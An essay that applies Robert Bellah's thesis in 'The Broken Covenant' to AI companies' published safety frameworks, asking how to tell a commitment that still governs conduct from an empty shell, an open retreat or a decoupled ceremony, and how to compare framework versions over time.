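# Bellah's broken covenant thesis and the safety commitments of AI companies

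## Bellah's broken covenant and the safety promises of AI companies

The broken covenant thesis is an argument about the United States that the American sociologist Robert N. Bellah made in *The Broken Covenant* (1975). A covenant here is a lasting promise that binds a community to a shared purpose. Bellah believed that the Puritan settlers of New England had made one and that the founders of the republic had made another. By the 1970s, he thought, Americans still had the words and institutions of those promises but had lost most of the conviction behind them. Bellah (1927–2013) taught at the University of California at Berkeley for thirty years, according to The Immanent Frame's profile, *Robert N. Bellah*, and wrote mostly on the sociology of religion.

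Since 2023, several companies that build advanced AI systems have also made public promises about which dangerous abilities they will look for in a new model and what they will do before releasing a model that has one. Each of these promises is a safety commitment, meaning a public statement by an AI developer that it will do, or refrain from doing, something for the sake of safety. Keeping a commitment can mean holding back a product while a rival releases one, and companies have revised the wording over time. Someone reading the current version can't tell from the text alone whether it still governs what the company does or is there for show. Bellah wrote a book about a similar problem in a much larger case. He is not known to have written about AI companies, and he is not responsible for this application of his thesis to them.

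### The hopeful essay of 1967

Bellah was more optimistic at first. In *Civil religion in America* (1967), an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, he argued that the United States had a public religion distinct from its churches, which he called civil religion, a phrase from Rousseau. It consisted of beliefs, symbols and rituals about sacred things that most Americans could share. It had scriptures, such as the Declaration of Independence and the Gettysburg Address, and holidays, such as Memorial Day. Its God cared more about law and right than about salvation. Its political value was that it set a standard above the nation. If the will of the people is not the measure of right and wrong, a majority can be wrong, and a critic can say so by appealing to the nation's own beliefs and symbols.

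The essay opens with John F. Kennedy's 1961 inaugural address, which mentions God three times, all in the opening and closing paragraphs. Bellah accepted that nobody has to take such solemn words at face value, but he argued against dismissing them as decoration because they often point to commitments that people leave unspoken in everyday life. That seems fair, though solemn words can also reflect little commitment. One of his historical remarks helps a little with this difficulty. Bellah thought it had been hard to use Jefferson's and Lincoln's words on behalf of special interests, and he pointed to the defenders of slavery, who came to reject the thinking of the Declaration. If people have to disown a text before they can comfortably act against it, the text still has some influence on them.

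In 1967 Bellah thought the civil religion was "still very much alive" and facing a third "time of trial". The first two had concerned independence and slavery, and the third concerned how a powerful country should act in a revolutionary world. Writing during the Vietnam War, he conceded that people were using the civil religion as a cloak for petty interests, but he still thought it could grow. The chapter *Broken Covenant Redux* (2019) describes his essay as the product of a time of crisis, but hopeful in tone.

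### The argument of *The Broken Covenant*

Bellah's tone had changed four years later, when he gave six lectures at Hebrew Union College in Cincinnati in the autumn of 1971. He revised them repeatedly and published them as the six chapters of *The Broken Covenant* (1975). The second edition (1992) added a later article and a new preface. In the original preface, Bellah describes the book as an interpretation of cultural meaning whose value does not lie in new data, and he treats explanation by social and economic causes as a separate, complementary job. This matters for anyone hoping to derive a test from the book, whose evidence consists of sermons, speeches, novels and poems.

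In the preface, Bellah also states his premise that a society holds together because its members share an understanding of right and wrong, which rests on a shared religious picture of the world. This understanding gives the society legitimacy when it roughly lives up to its own standards, and gives critics a standard to judge it by when it doesn't. Bellah says openly that he assumes this premise and does not defend it.

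In the first chapter, *America's Myth of Origin*, Bellah discusses the sermon that John Winthrop, the first leader of the Massachusetts Bay Colony, preached on board ship in 1630. Winthrop told the settlers that they had entered into a covenant with God, that they had drawn up its articles themselves, and that God would expect strict performance. The articles required them to give up luxuries to supply other people's necessities, and to treat one another's condition as their own. Winthrop also warned that they could break the covenant by "dissembling" with God while they sought great things for themselves and their descendants. In other words, he foresaw people who would keep professing the covenant while pursuing private gain.

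Bellah's thesis depends on the difference between a covenant and a contract. The British rabbi Jonathan Sacks explains it in a passage that The Rabbi Sacks Legacy reprints as *Covenants Transform*. In a contract, such as when a driver pays a mechanic to mend a car, both parties act out of self-interest. People in a covenant pledge faithfulness to one another and keep the pledge out of loyalty, even when it calls for sacrifice. *Equality and Covenant Theology* (2016) makes a similar distinction for the Puritans, whose sense of mutual obligation goes beyond what a bargain among self-interested people can explain.

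Some Americans saw early on what would follow if the bargain replaced the pledge. Bellah quotes the Calvinist preacher Nathaniel Niles, who in 1774 attacked the idea that government is a contract for the mutual defence of private property. Niles remarked that pirates and gangs of robbers live together on the same principle. He also warned that a person whose heart has left the community will serve it unreliably, and not at all where service requires self-denial. By the 1790s the opposite view was gaining support. James Wilson, one of the framers, praised the new Constitution for checks that made it advantageous "even for bad men to act for the public good". On that theory, well-designed rules can work without virtue. Bellah calls the conflict between the two positions a central theme of his book.

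Two of the middle chapters deal with the people the covenant left out. *America as a Chosen People* begins with the fact that the promised land already had inhabitants, and the fourth chapter discusses immigrants and other groups who differed from the early colonists.

In *Salvation and Success in America*, Bellah traces how the meaning of salvation changed over some two hundred years while the vocabulary stayed much the same. The Puritan minister Cotton Mather told Christians to work hard at their trades, but warned them not to let work displace the care of their souls. Benjamin Franklin learned from Mather and kept nearly every element of the Puritan scheme, including its discipline, but he dropped the rebirth and the covenant and aimed for worldly advancement and public usefulness. After the Civil War, with industrial capitalism dominant, success narrowed further to mean money. In 1901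 William Lawrence, the Episcopal bishop of Massachusetts, announced that "Godliness is in league with riches".

Many Puritans did very well financially, and Bellah does not claim that Mather's generation was indifferent to wealth. But they insisted that God and money could conflict, and that a Christian would sometimes have to choose between them. Lawrence thought the two always agreed, so he saw no choice to make. Probably the book's most widely applicable observation is that a community can go on reciting a principle after it has stopped believing that the principle could ever require a sacrifice.

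Alongside this change, Bellah describes the growing authority of technical reason, his term for reasoning about how to do something efficiently, whatever the goal. In the last chapter, *The Birth of New American Myths*, he says that technical reason becomes a problem when it loses its connection to any larger purpose, because it cannot supply one itself. Twentieth-century Americans handed questions about the public good to experts and administrators as if only the method were in doubt. Bellah's examples are urban renewal and the welfare system, where in his view purely administrative solutions created new problems. He even suggests that the nation's punishment for breaking its covenant might be its success as the most developed society in the world.

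### External and internal covenant

All of this leads up to the book's best-known sentence, in chapter six: "Today the American civil religion is an empty and broken shell." Bellah explains it with a long-standing Puritan distinction between external and internal covenants. The external covenant consists of the written rules and institutions, such as the Constitution and the Bill of Rights. The internal covenant is the shared conviction that makes people hold to those rules.

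Bellah thinks external covenants are necessary because people are not angels and any society needs law and restraint. In the first chapter, he explains that the Constitution had to be an external covenant because it had to unite convinced republicans with the lukewarm. But a republic has no despot to frighten its citizens into obedience. Bellah takes from Montesquieu, the French political theorist, the idea that each form of government depends on a particular motive: despotism on fear, monarchy on honour, and a republic on the virtue of its citizens, who must love it enough to put the common good first. Without that virtue, citizens have little reason to follow the rules when doing so hurts them. Jefferson's followers and the evangelicals of 1800 already worried that citizens soon lose their attachment to a constitution and merely pursue their own interests under it.

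The Puritans had a practical version of the same difficulty. They wanted a church of the truly converted but could not see into anyone's soul, so they examined candidates' accounts of their conversion and asked about their character. The theologian Jonathan Edwards later worked out twelve signs of a genuine conversion. He looked mainly at the last, which was how the convert went on to live, and described it at greatest length.

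Bellah restated the point in political terms in *Religion and the Legitimation of the American Republic* (1978), an article he added to the second edition. A republic depends on citizens who will sacrifice some of their own interest. A liberal constitutional state is meant to get good results from self-interested people through the right mechanisms, an idea Bellah considered wildly utopian. He argued that the United States had tried to keep the rhetoric and spirit of a republic within the structure of a liberal state. By the 1970s the rhetoric was outdated, and politicians wanted an easy formula that would make it fit the times again.

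Bellah says that the covenant was broken "almost as soon as it was made". In the third chapter, he writes that the colonists founded their commonwealth on a great crime, the bondage and genocide of other races. He also grants, in the preface, that Americans in the 1970s held themselves to higher standards than their ancestors had on slavery, the treatment of minorities and the position of women. Since conduct never matched the covenant, a gap between the two cannot by itself show decline. One would have to show that the gap had widened or that people had stopped trying to close it.

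In the other passage, Bellah says that the state of the covenant in the 1970s was worse than an ordinary low ebb. Conviction has always come and gone, and religious and ethical revivals have repeatedly filled the external covenant with new devotion. In an ordinary ebb, the rules still work until the next revival, but he thought that in the 1970s they had stopped working. The people most responsible for the external covenant had betrayed it, and some of them, "including the highest of all", did not seem to understand what they had betrayed. He meant Richard Nixon and the Watergate scandal. He also refused to blame a small band of wicked men, because he thought leaders lose hold of a republic's principle only after a long corruption of the whole society.

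In this second passage, the shell differs from the ebb because the rules no longer restrain the people in charge of them. The familiar summary of Bellah, that the words survive but the devotion fades, is therefore slightly too simple, since devotion fades in the ebb too.

Bellah agreed with the abolitionist Theodore Weld, who had insisted that the country fulfil its old documents. William Lloyd Garrison, also an abolitionist, had wanted to reject them because the country used them so hypocritically. Nobody had ever fully carried out the Declaration or the Fourteenth Amendment, but Bellah thought that both had had some effect and that reaffirming them was the first step towards anything better.

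Bellah's next major book, *Habits of the Heart* (1985), turned from the nation's promises to the people who were supposed to keep them. It sold close to 500,000 copies in its first decade, according to the Los Angeles Times obituary, *Robert N. Bellah dies at 86; UC Berkeley sociologist* (2013). Bellah and his four co-authors feared that American individualism "may have grown cancerous" and might threaten freedom. They described utilitarian and expressive forms of individualism and, as The Christian Century recounts, recommended biblical religion and civic republicanism as antidotes. In *Individualism and the Crisis of Civic Membership* (1996), they found that individualism had grown stronger under the economic order of the time.

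### What the AI companies promised

In *The American Taboo on Socialism*, the fifth chapter of his 1975 book, Bellah complains that large firms make decisions of great political importance on economic grounds, with little democratic control. His example is the spread of office towers in San Francisco, where banks and steel companies had more influence than residents. Regulators did not help much, because they lacked funds or had come from the industries they regulated. Bellah calls this the inevitable outcome when private powers have an obligation to make a profit and none to the general welfare, and he explicitly declines to blame bad character.

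A safety commitment looks like an attempt to add a second obligation. The fullest kind appears in a safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections each one requires. Anthropic published the first well-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that later did.

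Most frameworks use if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, it will put certain protections in place before going further. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a person with basic training through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will not release it until it has safeguards that reliably block such help and security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model. Staff test each new model for the ability, usually at set stages of development. If the result crosses a threshold, the company has to show that the protections work; otherwise, nothing further happens. In the strictest version, the company also makes a pause pledge, promising to stop training or releasing models if the required protections are not ready.

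One advantage of the design is that a company can agree to it before anyone knows whether the danger is real, since its burdens apply only if the danger appears. Another is that outsiders know in advance what is supposed to happen, so they can check whether it does.

The first companies made these promises voluntarily because no law required a framework at the time. They were preparing for abilities that their models did not yet have, and legislatures had barely begun to consider those abilities. In 2025 California passed a statute that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. But the developer still writes most of the content. It chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results, and can amend the document.

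In Bellah's terms, the framework is the external covenant. The internal covenant would be a conviction, shared by executives and staff, that some models should be held back whatever a competitor is doing. The framework is a product of technical reason, and its thresholds and test procedures show engineers how to measure a risk. But people have to supply their own reasons for the company to accept a loss when the results are bad. The parallel with Bellah is loose. A sceptic could say that a company is a web of contracts and was never a covenant community, an objection that deserves a proper discussion later. One could also suspect that the frameworks were a bargain from the start, in which companies made promises in the hope of gaining public trust and lighter regulation.

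### A shell or an update

The difference is clearest at a binding moment, when a commitment, as written, requires the company to make a significant sacrifice. Suppose the company in the biology example finds, two weeks before a launch, that its new model has crossed the threshold and that the safeguards are not ready.

If the company launches on schedule and leaves the promise on its website, the commitment is a shell, because the company no longer follows it. A less blatant version may be more common. Managers decide that week that "crossing the threshold" requires more than their own testers had understood, and they decide something similar the next time. The wording stays the same, but the rule never stops a launch. Weaker evidence of a shell would be that the executives in charge could no longer explain what the rule was for, which is close to Bellah's complaint about Nixon's White House.

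Suppose instead that the company had discovered months earlier that its test measured textbook knowledge and was a poor measure of real danger. It replaces the test and publishes its reasons with a copy marking every change, and the new rule would still have stopped the launch that the old rule was meant to stop. This is an ordinary revision, a change that responds to new information and serves the original purpose at least as well as before. Frameworks for a technology that changes every few months will need many such revisions. An unchanged framework might even be a bad sign, if it shows that nobody at the company has needed to consult it.

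A company can also announce that it will no longer delay launches on these grounds, perhaps because its competitors won't delay theirs. This is an open retreat, a public change that makes a commitment demand less. The commitment is not a shell, because the company's words and conduct agree again afterwards, though at a lower standard. The company has disowned a text it could not easily reinterpret, roughly as defenders of slavery did with the Declaration of Independence. Both a shell and an open retreat can be forms of decay, meaning the loss of a commitment's power to change costly decisions. Someone can detect an open retreat by comparing two versions of the document, but detecting a shell requires knowing what the company did.

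Bellah's ordinary low ebb also has a counterpart. Staff may be cynical about the framework and the chief executive bored by it, but the company still delays a launch by a month because the safeguards aren't ready. The external covenant constrains the company, so these attitudes don't make it a shell. The hardest case to judge is a company that has not yet reached a binding moment. It may have an unchanged text and a clean record, but neither is much evidence of what it will do when keeping the promise requires a sacrifice.

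## What Bellah's argument predicts, and the objections to using it

Bellah did not write a test, and some early readers had trouble finding a firm diagnosis in his book. Philip Amerson complained in Sojourners' *Review of Robert Bellah's The Broken Covenant* (1976) that he could never be certain whether the central crisis was Vietnam, political corruption, selfish individualism, economic exploitation or racism. Anyone who applies the book to an AI company therefore has to make its claims more precise. The best place to start is the last chapter, where Bellah describes the empty shell and makes or implies five claims about it: people still recite the words, their conduct departs from them, the people in charge no longer seem to understand what they have betrayed, the fault runs through the whole society, and success caused it. Each claim can become a question about a company, as long as one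 decides beforehand which answers would count against the charge.

### The marks of a shell

A promise can be called a shell only if people still recite it. Bellah's example is the Pledge of Allegiance, which Americans go on reciting although Bellah thinks its closing words about liberty and justice for all do not describe the country. AI companies do the equivalent when they keep a safety framework on their website, cite it to legislators, and refer to it in the report on each new model. If a company has withdrawn the promise, there is no shell, though there may be other problems. But a company that keeps its promises will recite them too, so recitation proves little. Its tone may be slightly more informative. Bellah noticed that many famous nineteenth-century preachers kept warning about the dangers of wealth, but that their warnings became "ever more perfunctory". A safety report looks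 perfunctory in the same way if it reuses last year's paragraphs for a much more capable model, but not if it records an awkward test result and what staff did about it.

The main evidence is a company's conduct. The clearest sign that a safety commitment is an empty shell is that the company doesn't make the promised sacrifice when the commitment requires it. A documented delay would count against that charge, and so would a finished model that the company held back for the reason its framework gives. But a single lapse shouldn't settle the matter. By Bellah's own account, Americans broke their covenant from the beginning, and later generations repaired some of the damage. So it matters what the company does next. If it discovers that staff skipped a required test, says so publicly, runs the test and holds the next launch until the result is in, the rule still partly constrains the people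 who run the company. If managers instead reinterpret the rule each time, it probably no longer constrains them.

Bellah thought it even worse that some leaders "do not even seem to understand what they have betrayed". Understanding is hard to observe from outside, but the preface suggests where to look. Bellah treats the erosion of moral language as a symptom, and says that Americans had come to explain motives by interest where they had once spoken of virtue and conscience. One could ask an executive what a particular threshold is for. An answer about keeping people from using the model to make a weapon gives the threshold's purpose. If the executive mentions only customer trust, readiness for regulation and a strong position against competitors, people at the company may have lost sight of that purpose. It is probably more useful to ask what test result would make the company hold a model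 back, since anyone who understands the threshold should be able to describe one.

This is still weak evidence, because a fluent hypocrite would pass, an honest engineer who speaks badly might fail, and companies coach their executives for such questions. The charge also can't depend on misunderstanding, since a chief executive who fully understands a rule and breaks it for money has still made a shell of it.

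Bellah blamed Watergate on the whole society. He may have been right, but he inferred the state of the society from that of its leaders, and someone judging a company would need separate evidence of how far the fault had spread. That evidence would include whether the people who ran the tests, the people who approved the launch and the board all knew, whether anyone objected, and whether the same thing happened under a different chief executive. If one executive overrode the process, others resisted and the board reversed the decision, the fault was limited to part of the company.

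Bellah also uses a story to warn against looking for villains. In 1973 a young Navajo student, Larry Casuse, took the mayor of Gallup, New Mexico, hostage at gunpoint and died in the ensuing confrontation with police. The mayor owned a tavern that catered to Indians and also chaired a project against alcoholism. Casuse and his friends had been interested in a Navajo idea of "false people", hypocrites so lacking in feeling that they hardly count as human. A company that sells a risky technology while leading the work on its risks is open to a similar complaint. Bellah has some sympathy with Casuse, but he thinks the student made a classic American mistake by separating the false people so sharply from the human beings. Someone who blames a company's lapse on its founder's bad character has probably stopped looking for causes too early.

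Bellah's claim that success itself is the cause is the most distinctive of the five and the least secure. He argues that economic and technological advance gave power to people who answer to no democratic process and turned individuals into mobile, competitive achievers. At a company, growing sales might make each week of delay more expensive, and new staff who had no part in writing the promise might outnumber those who did. Executives might start to argue that being ahead of competitors is what makes the company safe, so that safety and success never conflict, much as Bishop Lawrence argued about godliness and riches.

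The opposite is also plausible, because a company can afford a delay when it has plenty of money but not when it is running out. If companies delayed launches more readily as they grew richer, or weakened their promises mainly when they were falling behind, Bellah's explanation would be wrong for this industry. The period in which safety is also profitable doesn't help to decide between these explanations. Bellah has the same difficulty with Benjamin Franklin, whose maxim that honesty is the best policy leaves it unclear whether he valued virtue for itself or for how it looked.

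The definition of a shell includes only the recitation and the conduct. The claims about understanding, the whole body and success are Bellah's account of how a society comes to have a shell, and a company could have one even if none of those claims applied to it. This narrow definition is useful to outsiders, who can sometimes compare a document with behaviour but can seldom find out what an executive believes.

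### Four combinations of text and conduct

Checking both the text of a commitment and the company's conduct gives four possible results, shown in the table below. A company keeps the text if the current version requires at least as much as the original, even if the wording has changed. Conduct means what the company does when the original commitment would have required a sacrifice.

| | **Conduct kept** | **Conduct dropped** |
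|---|---|---|
| **Text kept** | A working commitment. The promise stands and the company bears the cost of it. | A shell. The promise stands and the company no longer acts on it. |
| **Text weakened** | An open retreat on paper only. The company has withdrawn the promise but still behaves as it required. | An open retreat in practice. The company has withdrawn the promise and stopped behaving as it required. |

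Bellah's charge concerns only one of these outcomes, the standing promise that nobody acts on. A company that publicly deletes its pause pledge may deserve criticism, possibly harsher criticism, but the deleted pledge is not an empty shell, because it no longer misleads people who read the promise and believe it. Bellah's second chapter includes an example of this other outcome, quoting Herman Melville's poem *Clarel*, in which a people openly gives up all its covenants and tells God to depart, since "new ways we have found out, and better".

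If a company withdraws a promise to delay launches and then delays the next one anyway, that delay does as much good as it would have under the old rule. But outsiders have lost their grounds for expecting another delay, and the next chief executive won't have to justify breaking a rule. People who trust the current leaders may not mind this much, but Bellah would have, because he thought conviction needs institutions to last.

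Companies also move between the cells, and the order of events matters. If managers stop applying a rule in March and the company deletes it in September, the rule is a shell for six months, and the deletion only brings the wording into line with existing practice. Someone who compares the two published versions will record an open retreat in September and miss the earlier, more deceptive one.

It isn't obvious that the deletion made things worse. It ended the deception, but it also took away a promise that the company's critics could cite. In the 1830s Theodore Weld's circle of abolitionists argued from the Constitution as it stood, using the language of equal protection and due process that later went into the Fourteenth Amendment. Narrow court rulings then undermined that amendment for decades, but Bellah still calls it the charter for many of the advances of the twenty years before he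 wrote. An employee, a journalist or a judge can use a neglected promise in the same way, provided it hasn't been deleted. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm of misleading people in the meantime depends on how many people are relying on the promise and for what.

### Is a company enough like a covenant community?

Bellah's description of a shell comes from a theory about covenants, and a technology company differs from seventeenth-century Massachusetts in several ways that might invalidate the comparison.

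One objection is that a company writes its promise alone. Winthrop's settlers largely did too, but in the sermon Bellah quotes, Winthrop says that if God brings the ships safely to land, he will have ratified the covenant. After that the settlers could not revise the terms, whereas a company can amend its framework whenever its leadership agrees to. This difference changes the prediction but doesn't defeat the analogy. Americans who found the Constitution inconvenient usually had to evade it, because an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, while a company can rewrite the inconvenient part. We should therefore expect fewer shells, or promises that remain on paper but aren't followed, among companies than in Bellah's America. We should also expect companies to weaken their promises openly more often, except where publicity makes a rewrite embarrassing. A law like California's,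 which requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, gives them a further reason to weaken a rule openly before they stop following it.

The public's position is a more serious difference. People in a covenant pledge themselves to one another, but most of those whom a dangerous model could harm have pledged nothing, were never asked to, and cannot vote on an amendment. Winthrop told the settlers that the eyes of all people were upon them, which made the rest of the world an audience rather than a party to the covenant. The Indians and enslaved Africans who suffered most from the settlement were not parties either. Bellah counts their exclusion among the worst things about the covenant, so it would be strange to treat the public's exclusion as harmless in a company's case.

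This seems to defeat the idea of a covenant between an AI company and the public. The public has an assurance, and some people rely on it. A legislator may hold back a bill because the companies have promised to restrain themselves, or a researcher may take a job because of a company's safety framework. If the company then ignores its promise, these people can fairly say, without appealing to a covenant, that it misled them.

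Within the company, a covenant is at least possible. A sceptic would reply that a company is a web of contracts, in which people exchange work for salaries and shares. *Religion and Power in America Today* takes this doubt further. It argues that religion aims at salvation and politics at the common good, but that the economy has no comparable end and puts mere usefulness in its place. On that view, employees have nothing to be faithful to except their own advantage. This does not describe every company. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that names a public purpose alongside profit, and some people do take jobs at AI companies because they worry about AI. Whether they share a conviction strong enough to cost them money is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between companies and years. If they never shared one, it cannot have faded, but the company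 can still turn its promise into a shell, because people can break a bargain as well as a covenant.

The freedom of staff to leave matters less than it might seem, because New Englanders could leave too. Bellah remarks that when things got difficult, Roger Williams could go to Rhode Island. He also quotes the minister Increase Mather's complaint in 1676 that professed Christians were forsaking their churches for "land and elbow-room". A community can survive a lot of turnover. The danger is that the people who care most about a promise have the strongest reason to resign when the company breaks it, which leaves the decisions to colleagues who care less. Resignations are therefore evidence worth collecting, though people also resign over pay, quarrels and better offers.

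The most serious difference is that no company acknowledges a judge above itself, as the Puritans did. The Puritans could not have released themselves from their covenant even by a unanimous vote, because the other party was God. In *Prodigal Nation*, a review of the political scientist Andrew Murphy's book on American narratives of decline, Christopher Benson (2009) asks whether politicians' laments can persuade anyone, or even make sense, without divine punishment. His question applies at least as well to companies. A company's directors can release it from a voluntary promise, and if they do so openly, it is hard to say whom they have betrayed apart from the people who relied on it.

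Bellah's treatment of the Constitution narrows the difference a little. He notes that the Constitution, unlike the Declaration of Independence, does not explicitly appeal to anything more sacred than itself and its makers, yet he treats it as an external covenant that leaders can betray. A court can also act as a modest higher judge where a statute applies, and whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on what the directors think. But none of this gives the directors the sense of an obligation they cannot vote away, which was central to the Puritan idea.

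So Bellah's language of betrayal doesn't fit an openly withdrawn promise well. His description of a shell applies better to companies because it requires a text that has not been withdrawn, people who believe it and leaders who ignore it. A company can have all of these without being a covenant community.

### A genre that always finds decline

Bellah wrote in 1978 that the opposition to his idea of civil religion "has shown little unity". The biggest worry for anyone borrowing his argument is that it is a jeremiad, a sermon that laments a people's fall from its ideals. The literary scholar Sacvan Bercovitch studied the American version in *The American Jeremiad* (1978). According to Wood's summary in *Notes on The American Jeremiad*, Bercovitch holds that the preacher tries to unite the audience by creating tension between the ideal society and the real one. New England ministers were already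 preaching such sermons in the seventeenth century. If every generation is told that it has betrayed the founders, we learn little from hearing the same about the present one.

*Civil Religion* (1976) places Bellah's book in this tradition. The old preachers interpreted their congregation's troubles as punishment and worked back to the sin. On this reading, Bellah does the same with the troubles of the 1970s. The article does not object to this reasoning, but it would be a mistake to apply it to an AI company by concluding from a bad outcome, such as criminals misusing a model, that the company must have broken its word. A company can keep every promise and still have an accident, or break its promises for years without anything going wrong. The evidence has to come from what the company did when the promise applied.

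Bellah discusses the genre in his second chapter and thinks the constant denunciations did some good, because they kept alive the idea that even a chosen people can be judged. But he notes that the ministers denounced sabbath-breaking and profanity more often than the treatment of Indians and black people. Increase Mather was as scandalised by vain hairstyles as by greed for land. Critics of AI companies could make a similar mistake by seizing on a changed adjective in a framework and overlooking a serious risk that was never in the framework.

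Still, a lament can be true. Mather wrote that the first planters were satisfied with one acre for each person and later with twenty for each family, but that single owners now had hundreds or thousands. A historian could check that against the land records. The remedy for a biased genre is to make claims of this sort and to say in advance what would refute them. Instead of saying that a company has lost its soul, which no evidence could refute, a critic could say that it has released three models since it adopted a testing rule and ran the required tests before only one of them.

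Bercovitch also argued that Americans use their self-criticism as "a kind of no-fault insurance", as the literary critic Gerald Graff recounts in Commonplace's *On The American Jeremiad* (2014). In his account, the country shows its goodness when it does right, and shows even greater goodness when it does wrong and frankly condemns itself. Graff didn't see the harm at first, since measuring the country against an ideal sometimes leads people to correct real evils. The Bulwark's *How the American Jeremiad Can Restore the American Soul* still defends the jeremiad as a way to insist that America live up to its ideals. Graff changed his mind over an Occupy Wall Street slogan about the stolen American Dream. He concluded that if the richest one per cent have swindled everyone else, that is wrong whether or not it is un-American.

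Both points apply to AI companies. A company that publicly admits its failings tends to get credit for candour, and sometimes deserves it, but the admission doesn't replace the delay or safeguard it promised. And if releasing a model would be reckless, it would be just as reckless for a company that had promised nothing. A test based on a company's own commitments can show whether the company keeps them but not whether they are adequate, and it is bound to be easiest to pass for companies that promised least.

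### No golden age to measure from

Bellah's critics could also say that there was never a full covenant to decline from. Bellah largely agrees, and denies that eighteenth-century Americans were more virtuous than their descendants. *Robert Bellah and the Politics of "Civil" Religion* goes further and argues that the ideals Bellah attributes to American civil religion look suspiciously like his own socialist politics, and that they are unrealisable, so people will fall short whatever they do.

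The best reply comes from Murphy, who distinguishes two ways of lamenting decline. Some Americans, such as the leaders of the Christian Right, treat the past as a model the country should return to. Others, such as Abraham Lincoln and Frederick Douglass, appeal to unkept promises in the founding documents. In *Longing, Nostalgia, and Golden Age Politics*, Murphy (2009) prefers the second approach, arguing that nostalgia cannot do justice to a diverse society. Another advantage of this approach is logical, since it doesn't require a golden age. Douglass could hold the country to the Declaration without pretending that Jefferson's generation had lived up to it.

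A company's published framework can serve as the same kind of standard. It is much easier to meet than universal liberty and justice, because a company can run all the tests it has listed and wait until all the safeguards are in place. The objection still applies where the wording is vague. If a framework requires "appropriate" protections, readers can judge any launch to be a breach or not, depending on whether they are hostile or friendly to the company.

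The reply supports the accusation that a company isn't doing what it promised, which requires only comparing the promise with the conduct. It doesn't support the accusation of decay, which also requires evidence that the commitment once changed a decision in which the company had something to lose, and has since stopped doing so. The first frameworks date from 2023, and occasions when a commitment conflicts with what a company wants to do may be rare, so for many commitments there may be no period in which anyone can show that they worked. In those cases, one can conclude only that the company does not follow its rule and perhaps never did. That is still a serious finding, but it doesn't establish the loss that Bellah described.

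### Who the "we" is

*Civil Religion as Myth, Not History* (2019), an article by a historian at Northern Arizona University, proposes dropping the concept of civil religion and talking about nationalism instead. The author argues that Bellah's concept conceals questions of power and belonging. It implies that Americans shared a creed, but the creed mostly reflected the culture of the Anglo-Protestant majority, which often excluded or repressed other people. Republicanism, for instance, promoted the admirable ideal of putting the common good before one's own, but it was for white men only from the beginning. The author also revives an argument by Charles Long, a scholar of religion and contemporary of Bellah, that American religion consisted largely in retelling the mighty deeds of white conquerors, and that "clever priests" stepped in at each moment of possible change to keep the ritual going.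 The author suspects that Long had Bellah in mind.

The article grants that *The Broken Covenant* is much more self-critical than the 1967 essay, but Bellah still proposes there to renew the covenant, and someone would have to decide on whose terms. The complaint applies nearly unchanged to companies. When a company speaks of "our commitments", that includes a few people who can amend the framework and a great many who can't. For any commitment, it helps to ask who wrote it, who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, who profits from a launch and who would suffer if the decision were wrong. It also helps to read the exceptions. Bellah reports that many Americans took the Constitution's toleration of slavery as sure evidence that it was only an external covenant. A clause that lets a company lower its protections whenever a rival has done so might be similar evidence about a framework,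 because the people who wrote it decided in advance whose interests would give way.

### What Bellah adds to the idea of decoupling

Sociologists of organisations have a less dramatic account of promises that nobody acts on. John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argues that many organisations have formal rules and structures with little connection to their daily work because the outside world expects them. The rules bring legitimacy, which brings money and support. But following them strictly would often interfere with the work, so managers let practice diverge from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. People inside maintain the arrangement by assuming their colleagues act in good faith and by avoiding close inspection, which would expose the gap.

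Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, or carries it out so weakly that daily work stays the same. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation carries the policy out, sometimes at great expense, but the policy has little to do with the result it is supposed to produce. Bromley and Powell argued that the second kind was becoming more common because outside pressure for audits and transparency makes it harder to ignore a policy altogether.

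A shell is a case of policy-practice decoupling. Means-ends decoupling is harder to handle because the table of text and conduct doesn't capture it. An AI company could run every test in its framework, publish every report and install every safeguard, even though the tests don't measure the dangerous ability and a determined user can get round the safeguards in an afternoon. Its text and conduct agree, so the table would class its framework as a working commitment. Someone judging the company has to ask separately whether the promised measures reduce the danger. If Bromley and Powell are right about the effect of outside scrutiny, this question will probably become more pressing as laws oblige companies to follow their frameworks.

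Decoupling theory has clear advantages over Bellah's thesis. It doesn't assume that a covenant ever existed, it explains why sensible people would keep a rule they don't follow, and it suggests checking whether the company lets outsiders inspect its work. One could reasonably use it and leave Bellah out.

Bellah mainly adds a claim about time. On Meyer and Rowan's account, an organisation can decouple a policy from its work on the day it adopts it, and the arrangement could last for decades. Bellah describes people who once accepted real losses to keep a promise and whose successors no longer see why they should. If a company's framework was a ceremony from the start, the early records should show no case of the company accepting a real loss because of it, and experienced staff should know that nobody takes it literally. If Bellah's account fits, there should be an early delay or cancelled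 launch that people defended at the time by pointing to the danger, and later managers who, in a similar situation, did not think of the rule as a reason to stop.

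## Collecting the promises and comparing their versions

Bellah's thesis concerns change over time, so anyone who applies it to a company has to know what the company used to promise. This is the easier part of the evidence to gather, because AI companies publish most of the documents themselves, and two people who disagree about a company's motives can still agree that a sentence has disappeared. Comparing versions can show that a company has openly retreated from a promise, but it can't identify a shell, a promise that stays in print after the company has stopped honoring it.

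### What to collect

The verb usually decides whether a sentence counts as a safety commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it does. The same document says the company will "work toward a practice" of outside review for these reports, which is an aim. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which is a permission the company can't break. Aims and permissions are still worth recording under their own labels, because a common way to weaken a promise is to turn it into one of them.

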